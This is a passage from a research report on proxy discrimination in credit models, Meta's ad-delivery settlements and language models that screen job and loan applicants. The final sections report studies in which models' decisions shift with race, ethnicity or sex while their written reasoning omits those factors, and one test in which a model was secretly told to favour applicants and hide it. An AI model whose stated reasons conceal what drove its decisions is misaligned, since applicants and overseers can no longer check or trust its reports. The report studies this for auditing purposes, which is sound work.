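A more flexible model can hurt one group in two ways. Suppose one group's incomes are all either very low or very high, and another group's are all in the middle, with the same average. If very low and very high incomes carry more risk for everybody, a model that can fit a curve will rate the first group as riskier, even though it isn't using income to identify the group's members. Fuster and colleagues attribute this kind of effect to flexibility. Now suppose that income has no bearing on default, but members of the first group default more often. A model that fits a straight line can't use income to penalise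 them, because both groups have the same average income, but one that fits a curve can do so by penalising both extremes. Fuster and colleagues call this triangulation, and it is what this report calls substitution.

To separate the two, they added race to each model and measured how much accuracy improved. One measure was R², the share of variation in defaults that a model explains. It is low here because defaults are rare.

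| Model | R² without race | R² with race |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0280 | 0.0281 |
| Random forest | 0.0323 | 0.0329 |

The full improvement, from the top left of the table to the bottom right, is 0.0049. Race accounts for 2% of that if it is added first and 12% if the method changes first, and the more flexible method accounts for the rest. In several such calculations by Fuster and colleagues, the method accounted for between 88% and 98% of the gain on every measure except precision, the proportion of predicted defaults that actually happen. On precision, race and its interactions with other factors accounted for as much as 31%.

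The random forest was also better at predicting which borrowers were Black or Hispanic. The score rose only from 0.7485 to 0.7527, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though Fuster and colleagues call the improvement striking.

The top row of the table suggests why triangulation mattered so little. Adding race to the traditional model barely improved it, so a proxy had little missing information to supply. Group membership was worth 20 points in the invented scorecard, but apparently close to zero in these data once the model had the standard facts. That may not hold for car loans or credit cards, or for a lender that can see people's shopping or phone records. The inputs in this study didn't include neighbourhood.

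The calculation also breaks down the gain in accuracy, not the effect on borrowers. Fuster and colleagues simulated a competitive market in which lenders set interest rates using each model. Switching to the random forest raised the share of Black applicants accepted from 77.7% to 79.3%. But Black borrowers' average rate rose from 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points above the market average, while white non-Hispanic borrowers' average rate fell slightly, from 0.08 to 0.09 points below it. Rates also varied more among borrowers of the same race, especially among Black borrowers. A more accurate model can therefore widen a racial gap in interest rates mostly without inferring borrowers' race, and an examiner searching it for proxies might find little to object to.

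### The cost of a simpler model

One response would be to keep lending models simple, which also makes them easier to read. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that such simplicity harms disadvantaged groups.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem concerns a decision-maker who ranks applicants and accepts them from the top. A simple rule sorts people into cells, as a short decision tree does, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. Each cell is defined by some features and ignores the rest, and at least one cell must mix people of different quality. They assume that group membership makes no difference once all the other features are known, and that the advantaged group makes up a larger share of the people with better combinations of features. A technical condition rules out coincidental ties between averages.

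An example with 200 applicants, 100 from each group, satisfies the two main assumptions:

| Applicant has | Chance of repaying | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income and savings | 95% | 50 | 20 |
| Steady income only | 80% | 20 | 20 |
| Savings only | 70% | 20 | 25 |
| Neither | 50% | 10 | 35 |

In this example, the lender has money for 70 loans and looks only at income to keep its rule readable. It picks at random from the 110 people with steady incomes. The first row below shows the result, and the other rows show the results under different rules.

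| Rule for choosing 70 borrowers | Average chance of repaying | Disadvantaged group's share |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | 89.5% | 36% |
| Strongest disadvantaged applicants first, then income only | 90.2% | 44% |
| Income and group membership | 90.7% | 0% |
| Income and savings, ignoring group | 95% | 29% |

The second rule does better than the first on both measures. It starts with the 20 disadvantaged applicants who have income and savings, whom the simple rule had grouped with weaker ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any simple rule, some other rule does at least as well on both measures however many people the lender accepts, and strictly better on both for at least one number of acceptances.

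Their second result, which bears more directly on proxies, is that ignoring a relevant feature can give a lender a reason to use group membership. In the first table, applicants with the same income and savings are equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to, so a lender that knows both has no reason to ask about group. If the lender ignores savings, group membership helps predict repayment. Among people with a steady income, 90.7% of the advantaged group repay, compared with 87.5% of the disadvantaged group. A lender that cares only about repayment now has a reason to use group membership, and in this example it would give the disadvantaged group no loans. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that employers who could no longer see criminal records were in a similar position. If the law forbids using group membership, the same lender has a reason to look for permitted features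 that correlate with it.

Inspection can create proxies this way even if the ban and the lender's goal stay the same. If the lender drops savings only so that an examiner can understand its rule, then inspection has made group membership worth guessing. But this is a theorem about incentives and doesn't estimate their size. The incentive will be tiny if the dropped feature hardly mattered.

The promised improvement is also of limited use to lenders, because the second rule treats applicants differently according to their group, which the Act generally forbids. If a lender obeys the ban and only adds savings, repayment is much better but the disadvantaged group's share falls from 36% to 29% (last row). Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that a fully detailed rule can do worse on equity than a simple one at some acceptance rates. Some readable models also aren't simple in their sense, since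 a scorecard can keep every feature and add up the points.

### Reading a model and testing it

Kleinberg and Mullainathan, with the economist Jens Ludwig and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A loan officer may lie about his reasons or not know them, and nobody can rerun his decision with one fact changed. Whoever builds an algorithm must choose an outcome to predict, past cases to learn from and a list of inputs. If the law requires firms to keep records of these choices, an investigator can examine each one and run the finished model on as many invented applicants as needed.

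None of this depends on the model being simple. An examiner who reads the invented scorecard learns only that a finance-company loan lowers the score by 22 points. An examiner who also has the lender's data could refit the model with group membership included and see that the weight falls to 10. The same test would work on a random forest, but the examiner would have to compare predictions because a forest has no single weight for each feature. Simpler models are easier to explain to an applicant, but these arguments give little reason to think they are safer if the examiner has the data and can run the model.

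Access to data is the weak point. Outside mortgages, Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about an applicant's race, so a credit card company usually has no record of it to hand over. Federal examiners have therefore estimated race from surnames and addresses, which are themselves proxies. The four authors' case also depends on firms being required to keep the records and open them to investigators, and on the law treating what an investigator finds as a violation.

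### The rule of April 2026

Until 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". A lender could justify a practice only if it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means couldn't reasonably meet as well. The commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude more women and minority applicants but would probably be lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness.

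On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, published a final rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it unchanged, and the rule took effect on 21 July. It is still unlawful for a lender to use neutral criteria as proxies to discriminate intentionally (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). None of the rule's main changes concerns lenders' duty to give reasons.

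The bureau's legal argument is based on the wording of the statutes. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the main federal laws on employment, age discrimination and housing, and the bureau thinks it did so because those laws contain language about effects. The credit Act forbids discriminating "on the basis of" a trait and has no such language. When the Federal Reserve added the effects test to Regulation B in 1977, it relied solely on congressional committee reports. The bureau also cites a 2025 executive order that tells agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

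Those committee reports are the best evidence against the bureau. The Senate's 1976 report describes courts and agencies as "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and cites the Supreme Court's leading employment case on disparate impact as a guide. The bureau quotes the passage and accepts that a House report supports the same reading. The dispute is therefore over whether a committee report can supply what the statute's text leaves out. The Supreme Court has never decided this for the credit Act, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

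The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second challenge to the rule. The plaintiffs object to the end of the effects test and to two other changes. One narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The plaintiffs say this ban used to stop lenders from keeping their branches and marketing out of Black neighbourhoods. The other change restricts special purpose credit programmes, through which a lender could openly reserve loans for a disadvantaged group.

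Some disparate-impact claims survive the rule. Mortgage applicants can still bring them under the Fair Housing Act, because a CFPB regulation can't overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing such claims under that Act. People refused a car loan or a credit card can't rely on the Act, but state law may help them. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student-loan company Earnest. She had accused it of using the average default rate at an applicant's college in a way that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

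Federal enforcement has narrowed more than the text of the rule requires. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau told Congress it no longer uses disparate impact and looks for direct evidence of intent. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

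### What lenders now have reason to do

The change reduces one kind of inspection, because lenders no longer have to justify unequal results under this Act. They still may not use protected traits, and they still have to give reasons. The rule has been in force for less than five months, so it is too early to know how lenders will respond.

The lender with the invented scorecard now faces less legal risk. Nobody there chose the finance-company loan as a factor because it tracks the protected group, and the fitting procedure raised its weight from 10 points to 22 without anyone intending it. A claim that requires proof of intent is therefore unlikely to succeed. Under the effects test, a refused applicant could at least ask whether another scorecard would serve the lender as well with less harm. She might have lost, since the extra 12 points do make the lender's predictions more accurate and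 courts have often accepted weaker justifications. But the risk of such a case gave lenders a reason to compare results across groups and look for alternatives.

Lenders may now prefer not to test how much of a variable's weight in a scorecard comes from group membership. A lender that runs the test and keeps the scorecard anyway hasn't necessarily discriminated on purpose. Under *Feeney*, it would have to keep the weight because of its effect on the group. But a memorandum recording the result could help a plaintiff argue that it did, and a lender that never ran the test has no such memorandum. If enforcement depends on direct evidence of intent, careful lenders will produce less of it, whether or not their decisions change.

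America's Credit Unions' *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* argues that removing the effects test will reduce uncertainty and remove a deterrent to "innovative, inclusive credit programs". The rule could have that effect if fear of being accused of discrimination has kept lenders from trying new data that would let them accept more people. Gillis's objection to lists of approved inputs supports part of that argument, although she wanted regulators to examine outcomes more closely in exchange.

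Lenders also have reasons not to change much. People can sue under the Act for up to five years after a violation, a court may reject the bureau's interpretation, and a later administration could restore the test. A national lender may find it easier to keep one model that meets the strictest state's rules than to build a separate one for the other states.

The restriction on special purpose programmes could push lenders in the opposite direction, towards proxies that favour disadvantaged groups. A bank that used to reserve certain loans for Black home buyers under a written plan may still want to reach them, and could offer the loans to first-generation buyers or to anyone buying in particular neighbourhoods. Much like Duke's law school, the bank would then have a neutral criterion and a file that may show why the bank chose it. The bureau's remaining test is whether a lender adopted a neutral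 criterion as a proxy with discriminatory intent, and it may apply more readily to this bank than to the one with the 22-point scorecard.

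## Facebook's advertising tools after two legal settlements

Gillis wanted regulators to test a lender's results instead of restricting its inputs. Legal settlements have imposed both remedies on Facebook's advertising system. A 2019 settlement with civil rights groups removed fields such as age and sex from one of its tools, and a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department required the company to measure who saw its housing advertisements.

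### How Facebook builds a lookalike audience

An advertiser that wants more customers like its existing ones can upload a list of its customers' names, email addresses or phone numbers. Facebook matches the list to user accounts, and the matched users become the "source audience". The advertiser then picks a country and an audience size, from 1% to 10% of the population. An algorithm determines which "common qualities" of the source audience matter and finds a new audience of the chosen size that shares them.

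This tool, called Lookalike Audiences, was part of a larger dispute. ProPublica had bought housing ads that excluded African Americans and Jews, and five discrimination cases followed between 2016 and 2018. The plaintiffs also objected that lookalike audiences could disadvantage people by sex, race or age, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (2019), which was one of them.

Facebook settled all five cases in March 2019. For housing, job and credit ads, the algorithm could no longer use users' age, sex, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code or whom they were "interested in". It could still use their country, region, profession and field of study. Facebook named the modified tool Special Ad Audiences and said it relied on similarities in online behaviour.

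The settlement therefore removed some likely proxies as well as protected traits. Relationship status, for example, was the proxy for applicants' sex in the bank's decision tree. But Facebook still had data on what its users did online.

### What removing the fields changed

In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared the new tool, Special Ad audiences, with the old one, lookalike audiences. They drew deliberately skewed lists of people from public voter records in New York and North Carolina. Both states' records include sex and age, and North Carolina's also include race. For the test on sex, they used lists of 10,000 voters with different proportions of men. They built one audience of each type from each list and showed both the same bland ad for Google's search engine.

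When the list contained only women, 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the lookalike audience were women, compared with 91.2% through the Special Ad audience. When it contained only men, the figures for men were over 99% and over 95%. Switching from an all-female list to an all-male one therefore raised the share of men by about 95 percentage points with the lookalike tool and about 86 with the Special Ad tool, so roughly nine-tenths of the effect remained after the fields were removed. The results for age were similar. Viewers averaged about 22 years old under either tool when the lists contained voters aged 18 to 24, and between 57 and 63 when the lists contained voters over 65.

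Race was harder to measure because Facebook doesn't report it. Sapiezynski and colleagues used Facebook's estimates of how many people an ad could reach. In their illustration, an ad could reach an estimated 81,000 people from a large list of white voters and 397,000 people in a lookalike audience. Excluding the white voters from the lookalike audience lowers the second estimate to 360,000. The 37,000 people excluded must be in both groups, so the lookalike audience contains about 46% of the white voters whom Facebook could reach. Repeating this with a list of Black voters shows whether the lookalike audience includes a larger share of one group than the other.

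| Source list | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters only | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters only | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters only | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters only | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this run the racial gaps were at least as wide without the removed fields. Repeating the test with 20 lists of each race gave a slightly smaller skew for Special Ad Audiences. Political lists produced similar skews. A Special Ad audience built from Democrats included 42.2% of the Democrats on a larger list and 25.8% of the Republicans, while the lookalike audience included 51.6% and 31.8%. In both cases Democrats were about 1.6 times as likely as Republicans to be included. The results for race and politics are less certain than those for sex and age because most people in these audiences weren't in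 the voter records.

The tool's purpose helps explain why removing the fields did so little. If an algorithm looks for what 10,000 randomly chosen women have in common, it will mostly find what women in general have in common. In the earlier regression, a single proxy restored about a quarter of the deleted trait's effect. Facebook has many more, and together they may predict sex almost perfectly.

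A single-sex list is an extreme case, so Sapiezynski and colleagues also imitated an employer looking for people like its current staff. They generated every address of two to five letters ending in "@fb.com", and Facebook matched these to about 11,000 users, presumably its own employees. When a job ad was shown to a Special Ad audience built from this list, 88% of the people who saw it were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first group and 15% of the second. Profession and field of study, which the settlement expressly allowed, may have contributed to these differences.

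The audit can't show whether the algorithm gave online behaviour more weight after losing the fields. It may have relied on that behaviour just as much before, with the sex field adding almost nothing. Someone at Facebook would have to compare the two algorithms' weights to find out. Either way, inspection is an unlikely cause, since the two tools differed in their inputs and had about the same skew. Sapiezynski and colleagues did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement.

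They also found a skew that changing the audience could not fix, because it arises when Facebook chooses which members of the audience see each ad, partly by predicting who will find it relevant. When the researchers sent job ads to a roughly balanced Special Ad audience, 72% of the people who saw the supermarket job ad were women, and 66% of those who saw the artificial intelligence job ad were men.

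### Measuring who sees an advertisement

The second settlement dealt with both stages. The federal housing department charged Facebook with housing discrimination in March 2019, and the Justice Department sued the company, by then renamed Meta, in June 2022. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled at once. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of that year. It also required Meta to build what it called the Variance Reduction System, which would make the people who saw a housing ad more closely resemble the people eligible to see it.

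The eligible audience is everybody who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. Meta weights these people by how many ads they saw, because somebody who scrolls all day has more chances to see a given ad. It then compares each group's share of this weighted audience with its share of the ad's "impressions", meaning the times the ad appeared on somebody's screen. "Variance" here has a special meaning, which is half the sum of the differences:

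variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of eligible audience − group's share of impressions|.

If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to remove it. Meta calculates the variance for race separately, using four groups (Black, Hispanic, white and other). It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and zip code. The first settlement had removed zip code as an input, but Meta now uses it to measure the result.

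Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) built the system at Meta, and their paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains how it corrects an imbalance. When a user is about to see an ad, the eligible ads compete in an automatic auction, and the one with the highest total bid wins. The system can multiply a housing ad's bid to change its chance of winning. It bases this decision on which groups have seen too little of the ad so far and on an "embedding", a list of numbers that summarises the user. Meta updates the information about groups only periodically and adds random noise to it to protect privacy.

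The system used reinforcement learning to learn when to raise a bid. Its reward rose with each impression that reached a group the ad was under-serving and fell with each one that reached a group it was over-serving. In the example, the system would have received more reward by raising bids for men.

But the system doesn't receive the individual user's sex or race. It can favour men only if the embedding indicates who is likely to be a man, and training rewarded it for using the embedding that way. By Tschantz's standard the embedding is a proxy, because the system uses it for its ability to track the trait. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) similarly argues that if the system succeeds, its effect is the same as using the traits directly. Meta had to equalize results and chose, for privacy, not to give the system each user's traits, so it built a proxy on purpose. Lipton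 and colleagues' hiring model favoured long hair for much the same reason, though it had far less information.

### Targets and compliance

In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for the share of housing ads that had to stay within a 10% variance and the share that had to stay within 5%. The targets rose in three steps during 2023. For ads with at least 300 impressions, the share that had to be within 10% began at 80.6% for sex and 69.7% for race. *Meta VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviews compliance, compares the final targets with Meta's results for May to August 2024.

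| Variance limit | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target, although about one in six ads with at least 300 impressions still had a racial variance above 10%. The table doesn't show how many ads would have met the limits without the system.

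Guidehouse calculated exactly the same percentages as Meta, but from totals that Meta supplied. It had no data on individual real users, so it tested Meta's sampling and race estimates on ten million invented ones. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the system that did not rely on Meta's totals. The researchers ran 36 pairs of identical ads for things such as golf, a hair product and university courses, and labelled one ad in each pair as housing to switch the system on. The ads went to lists of North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex. Without the system, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below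 5% without the system in 15 of the other 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

These figures somewhat overstate the system's performance. Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the ads run with the system on, and those ads were bound to fall fairly close to their own average. Still, ads that reached quite different audiences without the system reached similar ones with it, which is good evidence that it works.

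Alongside this improvement, ads with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more for each person reached. For the hair product, which Meta would otherwise have shown disproportionately to Black women, both groups being compared saw less of the ad in four of six tests. When Imana and colleagues instead used a method that splits the advertiser's budget, the ads reached more people in every group at a lower cost than with Meta's system. The reduced reach and higher cost therefore seem to come from Meta's design rather than from equal delivery itself.

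The settlement's measure also has gaps that a company could exploit:

- It counts impressions instead of people. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no variance by sex.
- It counts every ad above the minimum equally, whatever its size. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that if Meta let the largest 19% of ads miss the 10% limit for race, 79% of all impressions could escape the correction. They did not find that Meta does this.
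- It takes the advertiser's targeting as given. An ad aimed at a mostly white area can meet the target while reaching mostly white people.

Many ads also fall outside the settlement. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) raises the same concern about ads for education, insurance and healthcare, where Meta was not using the system at the time.

### Inputs against results

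Removing fields left almost all of the skew in place, while measuring delivery gave Meta a reason to reduce it. But comparing the two settlements is a poor test of these approaches, because the first changed how advertisers find an audience and the second changed how Meta delivers ads to one. The second settlement also ended the use of Special Ad Audiences for housing, so nobody tried setting a numerical target for them.

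Enforcement differed too. In 2019 Facebook paid an undisclosed sum, according to Multichannel News' *Facebook Settles Civil Rights Complaints, Suits, Related to Ad Platform*, and civil rights groups monitored its compliance for three years. In 2022 it faced the federal government, a court order and a regular outside review. The $115,054 fine, the legal maximum, can't have been much of an incentive, but the threat of returning to court may have been. By then Meta had also had three more years of criticism from journalists and researchers.

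A smaller comparison avoids most of these problems. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, without legally binding targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad under each label. Black users received 60–65% of impressions without the system, 55–60% with the job or credit label, and 43–44% with the housing label. The company, the ad and the basic system were the same, but the correction was much stronger under the housing label, where Meta had to meet a target. This is only one ad shown to three audiences, and Meta hasn't published its settings for the other categories. Still, the result suggests that measuring outcomes changes little unless somebody can enforce a limit on them.

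Meta's obligation to run the system for housing ads ended when the settlement expired on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly whether the system is still running. As of May 2026, Meta's rules for advertisers, *Special Ad Categories*, still barred lookalike audiences for housing, job and financial ads but didn't mention the system. Researchers could find out by running the paired ads again. If Meta has switched the system off, the housing label should no longer affect who sees the ad. If it has only relaxed the limits, the results for housing ads should now be closer to the earlier results for job and credit ads.

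## Language models that judge job and loan applicants

Employers and lenders can ask a language model to read an application, explain its reasoning and recommend a decision. Researchers can test whether race or sex affected the decision by changing the applicant's name and rerunning the model, and then check whether the written reasons mention race or sex.

### CVs that differ only in the name

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks had language models screen 111 real CVs from people in information technology. They changed only the names on each CV, to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models that anyone can download. Every prompt explicitly prohibited bias, using one of four instructions that ranged from a short reminder of discrimination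 law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

With the simple prompts of earlier studies, the ban seemed to work, and interview rates were nearly equal. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points. With details about Meta, for example, the gap for a model called Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11.

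Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase praising diversity from the text of Meta's careers page, so those phrases probably don't explain them.

Removing the names did not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymous CVs about membership in a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. With the names gone, the models used the college as a proxy for race. The bank refitted its model after deleting sex, but nobody retrained these models after removing the names, so the college can't have gained weight the way relationship status might.

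Karvonen and Marks searched three commercial models' explanations for words about race and sex, and also had GPT-4o read them, in conditions where the decisions were clearly skewed. They found no mention of either. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In one setting, it chose Black candidates and women 10 to 11 points more often. Its decisions on 63 CVs changed with the candidate's name, but its reasoning never mentioned this. Participants in the mock jury experiment similarly struck a juror partly because of his race but cited his job.

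Karvonen and Marks came close to running the experiment that the jury research lacked, one that kept the ban fixed and varied only the duty to give reasons. With Meta's details in the prompt, the commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they had to reason first. The gap came back when the prompt also limited interviews to the top 10%. For that test they used an older Claude model, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everybody. Having to give reasons therefore sometimes reduced the effect of race, but the stated reasons never revealed it. This was a weak form of inspection, however, because the prompt asked for reasoning without mentioning that anybody would check it.

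### Giving every candidate the same race inside the model

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks altered the models' internal calculations. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents each word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called an activation. Their method, affine concept editing, has four steps:

1. Run the model on invented scenarios that differ in the race of the person described, and average the activations for each group.
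2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction, u, that corresponds to race.
3. Find where each group's average lies along that direction, and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model reads a real CV, move every activation, v, along the direction until it reaches the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

Here v · u is the activation's position along the direction. If the two groups average 3 and −1, the midpoint is 1. The method would subtract 1.6 from an activation at 2.6 and add 1.5 to one at −0.5, without changing anything at right angles to that direction. Karvonen and Marks did the same for sex. Like Pope and Sydnor's correction, the method gives everybody the same value of the protected trait. Setting that value to zero instead of the midpoint left some models unable to give a valid answer.

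The correction reduced the gaps in the four downloadable models to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and the smallest model lost the most. The correction also worked for the college affiliations, although the direction came from scenarios that never mentioned these colleges. This is the best evidence that the models were inferring race from the college, because a difference in prestige between Howard and Georgetown could also explain the original gap.

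The method needs access to the model's activations, so an employer that rents a closed model can't use it. The tests also left out parts of real screening, including detailed job descriptions.

### Searching for factors that the reasoning leaves out

Karvonen and Marks knew which traits to test, but Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated the search for factors that nobody has thought of in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). In their pipeline, one language model reads 30 sample applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes factors that might influence a decision. Another writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the factor and one that removes or reverses it. A third discards factors whose two versions differ in other ways too.

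The model under test then decides on both versions. The pipeline flags a factor that shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would explain, provided the model's reasoning cites that factor in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant does. To test the pipeline, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants and not mention it. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 planted biases.

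They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. These are some of the factors they found:

| Model and task | Change to the application | Effect on approval rate | Changed pairs that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion instead of majority | +3.7 points | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity instead of majority | +6.0 points | 1.7% |
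| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal language instead of casual | +4.4 points | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, loans | Correct English instead of frequent errors | +3.5 points | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Woman instead of man | +4.3 points | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Fluent Spanish added | +4.0 points | 11.8% |

Not all of these biases are unfair. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, and an employer might have good reason to value Spanish. Correct English isn't a protected trait, but it could be a proxy for national origin because it correlates with where an applicant grew up. The pipeline doesn't test whether it acts as one.

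In one pair of applications, a janitor with a stated income of $156,564 asks Claude Sonnet 4 for a loan to buy a motorcycle. When the application describes him as Caucasian, the model's reasoning treats this income as implausible for a janitor and a possible sign of fraud, and the model rejects him. When it describes him as African American, the model describes the same income as strong and approves the loan. The model counts the income against him only when he is Caucasian, much as a prosecutor might give a reason for striking a juror only when the juror is Black. Income is not a proxy for ethnicity here, because it is the same in both versions.

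The mention rates are hard to interpret because each model answered each version only once, with some randomness, so some decisions would have changed anyway. The reported significance levels imply that about 350 of 2,500 pairs changed in the religion test, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If the 130 were due to chance, and chance produced as many in the other direction, religion decided only about 90 pairs, or a quarter of those that changed. Even a model that cited religion every time it mattered might then do so in only a quarter of the changed pairs, and the pipeline would still flag it. The actual rate of 12.4% suggests that the models mentioned religion in only some of the decisions it affected. For ethnicity, about 150 of 1,490 pairs changed, and the same calculation attributes some 60% of them to ethnicity, so a mention rate of 1.7% means the models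 almost never mentioned ethnicity when it affected the decision.

Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' traits much more openly than the other models did. It mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour, while in lending it called such facts irrelevant. The pipeline drops any factor that a model's reasoning discusses often enough, which explains some of the difference between Grok's results and those of the other models. But a model can call a trait irrelevant and still be influenced by it, and Arcuschin and colleagues think Grok has underlying biases similar to those of the other models.

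### Newer models and another country

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged about 24,000 pairs of invented candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points, compared with 1.6 points among American employers in a large field experiment. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026.

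The reversal is uncertain because only one model represents the earlier period. The absence of a gap in a newer model isn't conclusive either. Gao and colleagues named the employer in their prompts but did not describe its culture or tell the model to be selective, and the gaps in the 2025 study appeared when the prompts included those details. They also required one-word answers with reasoning switched off, so we can't tell from their results whether newer models have become more candid.

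The direction of the bias can also differ elsewhere. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, gave 18 models anonymous CVs written for jobs in Singapore. The CVs for each job had identical qualifications but listed different languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. Models could infer ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone, and sex from the other details. They tended to favour Chinese and Caucasian men, while Malay and Indian women often ranked lowest. Some of these details may be relevant to a job; a robotics club, for example, suggests technical interest. But when the CVs differed only in the stated language, which no job required, all four models tested chose the version suggesting a Chinese candidate most often.

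Tan and colleagues also varied whether the models had to write two or three sentences of explanation before deciding. With explanations, the average gap between the most and least favoured groups rose from 6.5 points to 7.2 when models compared two CVs, and from 6.3 to 7.2 when they scored CVs one at a time. The gap shrank for some models and grew for others, with no consistent, statistically significant effect. Together with the mixed American results, this suggests that asking a model for reasons does not reliably make it fairer or less fair.

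### What alignment training changed

Models may leave these factors out because of alignment training, in which developers adjust a model after its initial training to behave as they want. Often, people rate the model's answers, and developers train it to produce highly rated ones. The raters are somewhat like inspectors, since they read what the model says and mark down open racism. If this training moves prejudice into a less visible form, comparing models before and after alignment should reveal it.

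In an early comparison of this sort, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, 2024) took statements in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy", and matched many of them with versions in standard American English. Without mentioning race, they measured which adjectives, jobs and verdicts 12 models associated with the speaker. The models linked African American English to less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when it was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard American English.

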